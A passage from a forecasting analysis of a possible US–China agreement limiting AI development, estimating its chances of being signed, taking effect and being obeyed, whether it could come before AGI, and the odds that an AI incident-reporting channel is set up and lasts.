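The chance that the agreement is signed and later takes effect is about 8%, and the chance that both countries also comply is about 5%. The last two steps, taking effect and compliance, could happen after 2030. The range of 1% to 14% comes from using all the low estimates together and then all the high ones, so the true chance probably lies well inside it if the steps are the right ones.

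If the chance of signature were 35%, as Metaculus forecasts, the chance of all three steps would be 13%. Most of the disagreement with the central estimate is therefore about whether the two countries will sign, and some of it may come from counting weaker agreements.

The steps also affect one another. Negotiators could make signing more likely by dropping inspections or setting the limit above anything companies plan to build. Such an agreement would also be easy to obey, as New START's warhead limit was for Russia in 2011, but it would do little to reduce the danger. None of the three steps measures whether the agreement makes the world safer.

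### Whether a treaty could come in time

Many people want a limit in place before developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match humans at almost any intellectual task. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of a "minimal" version before 2028. These dates are uncertain because both men lead a company that is trying to build AGI and because definitions vary.

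The successful agreements in the timing table took a median of five and a half years to reach signature and eight to take effect. If serious talks on an AI limit began today, a typical agreement would be signed in mid-2032 and take effect at the end of 2034. Hassabis forecasts that AGI will arrive earlier, between late 2028 and late 2029. Only Kyoto went from proposal to signature in as little as two years.

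Governments can move faster when they have done the groundwork. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the test ban treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, after years of argument had shown which tests each side could detect. In 1991 Gorbachev answered Bush's nuclear cuts with his own in eight days, without a treaty. If AGI is a few years away, matching steps like these are more likely to come in time than a ratified agreement. The United States and China could prepare for them now by agreeing on how to count chips and test models. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

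Short timelines also make agreement harder to sustain. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state needs a higher chance of detecting cheating when a rival can arm quickly or gain a lot by succeeding. Both would be true if a few months of secret training could produce a decisive advantage.

### The odds for the incident channel

Countries are much more likely to agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents than on limits on AI development. A channel costs little, lets each side choose what to reveal, and requires nobody to stop building anything. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept it through every later collapse in arms control. Their 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea also outlasted SALT I and the ABM Treaty.

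The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to answer. China suspended several military channels in 2022 because the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

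The new channel also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the trade truce that has made the talks possible expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it again.

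The channel has perhaps a 75% chance of being in operation by the end of 2027, with named officials on both sides. If it is, it has perhaps a 70% chance of still being open at the end of 2030. The chance of both is about 53%, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%. The central estimate is roughly ten times the chance of a binding limit that both countries obey.

Even if the channel survives, the chance that each country would promptly use it to report a serious failure of its own is perhaps only 40%, because the report could embarrass a leading company and show a rival where the country's defences are weak. Governments have similar reasons to keep quiet about disease outbreaks, and the International Health Regulations have not overcome them.
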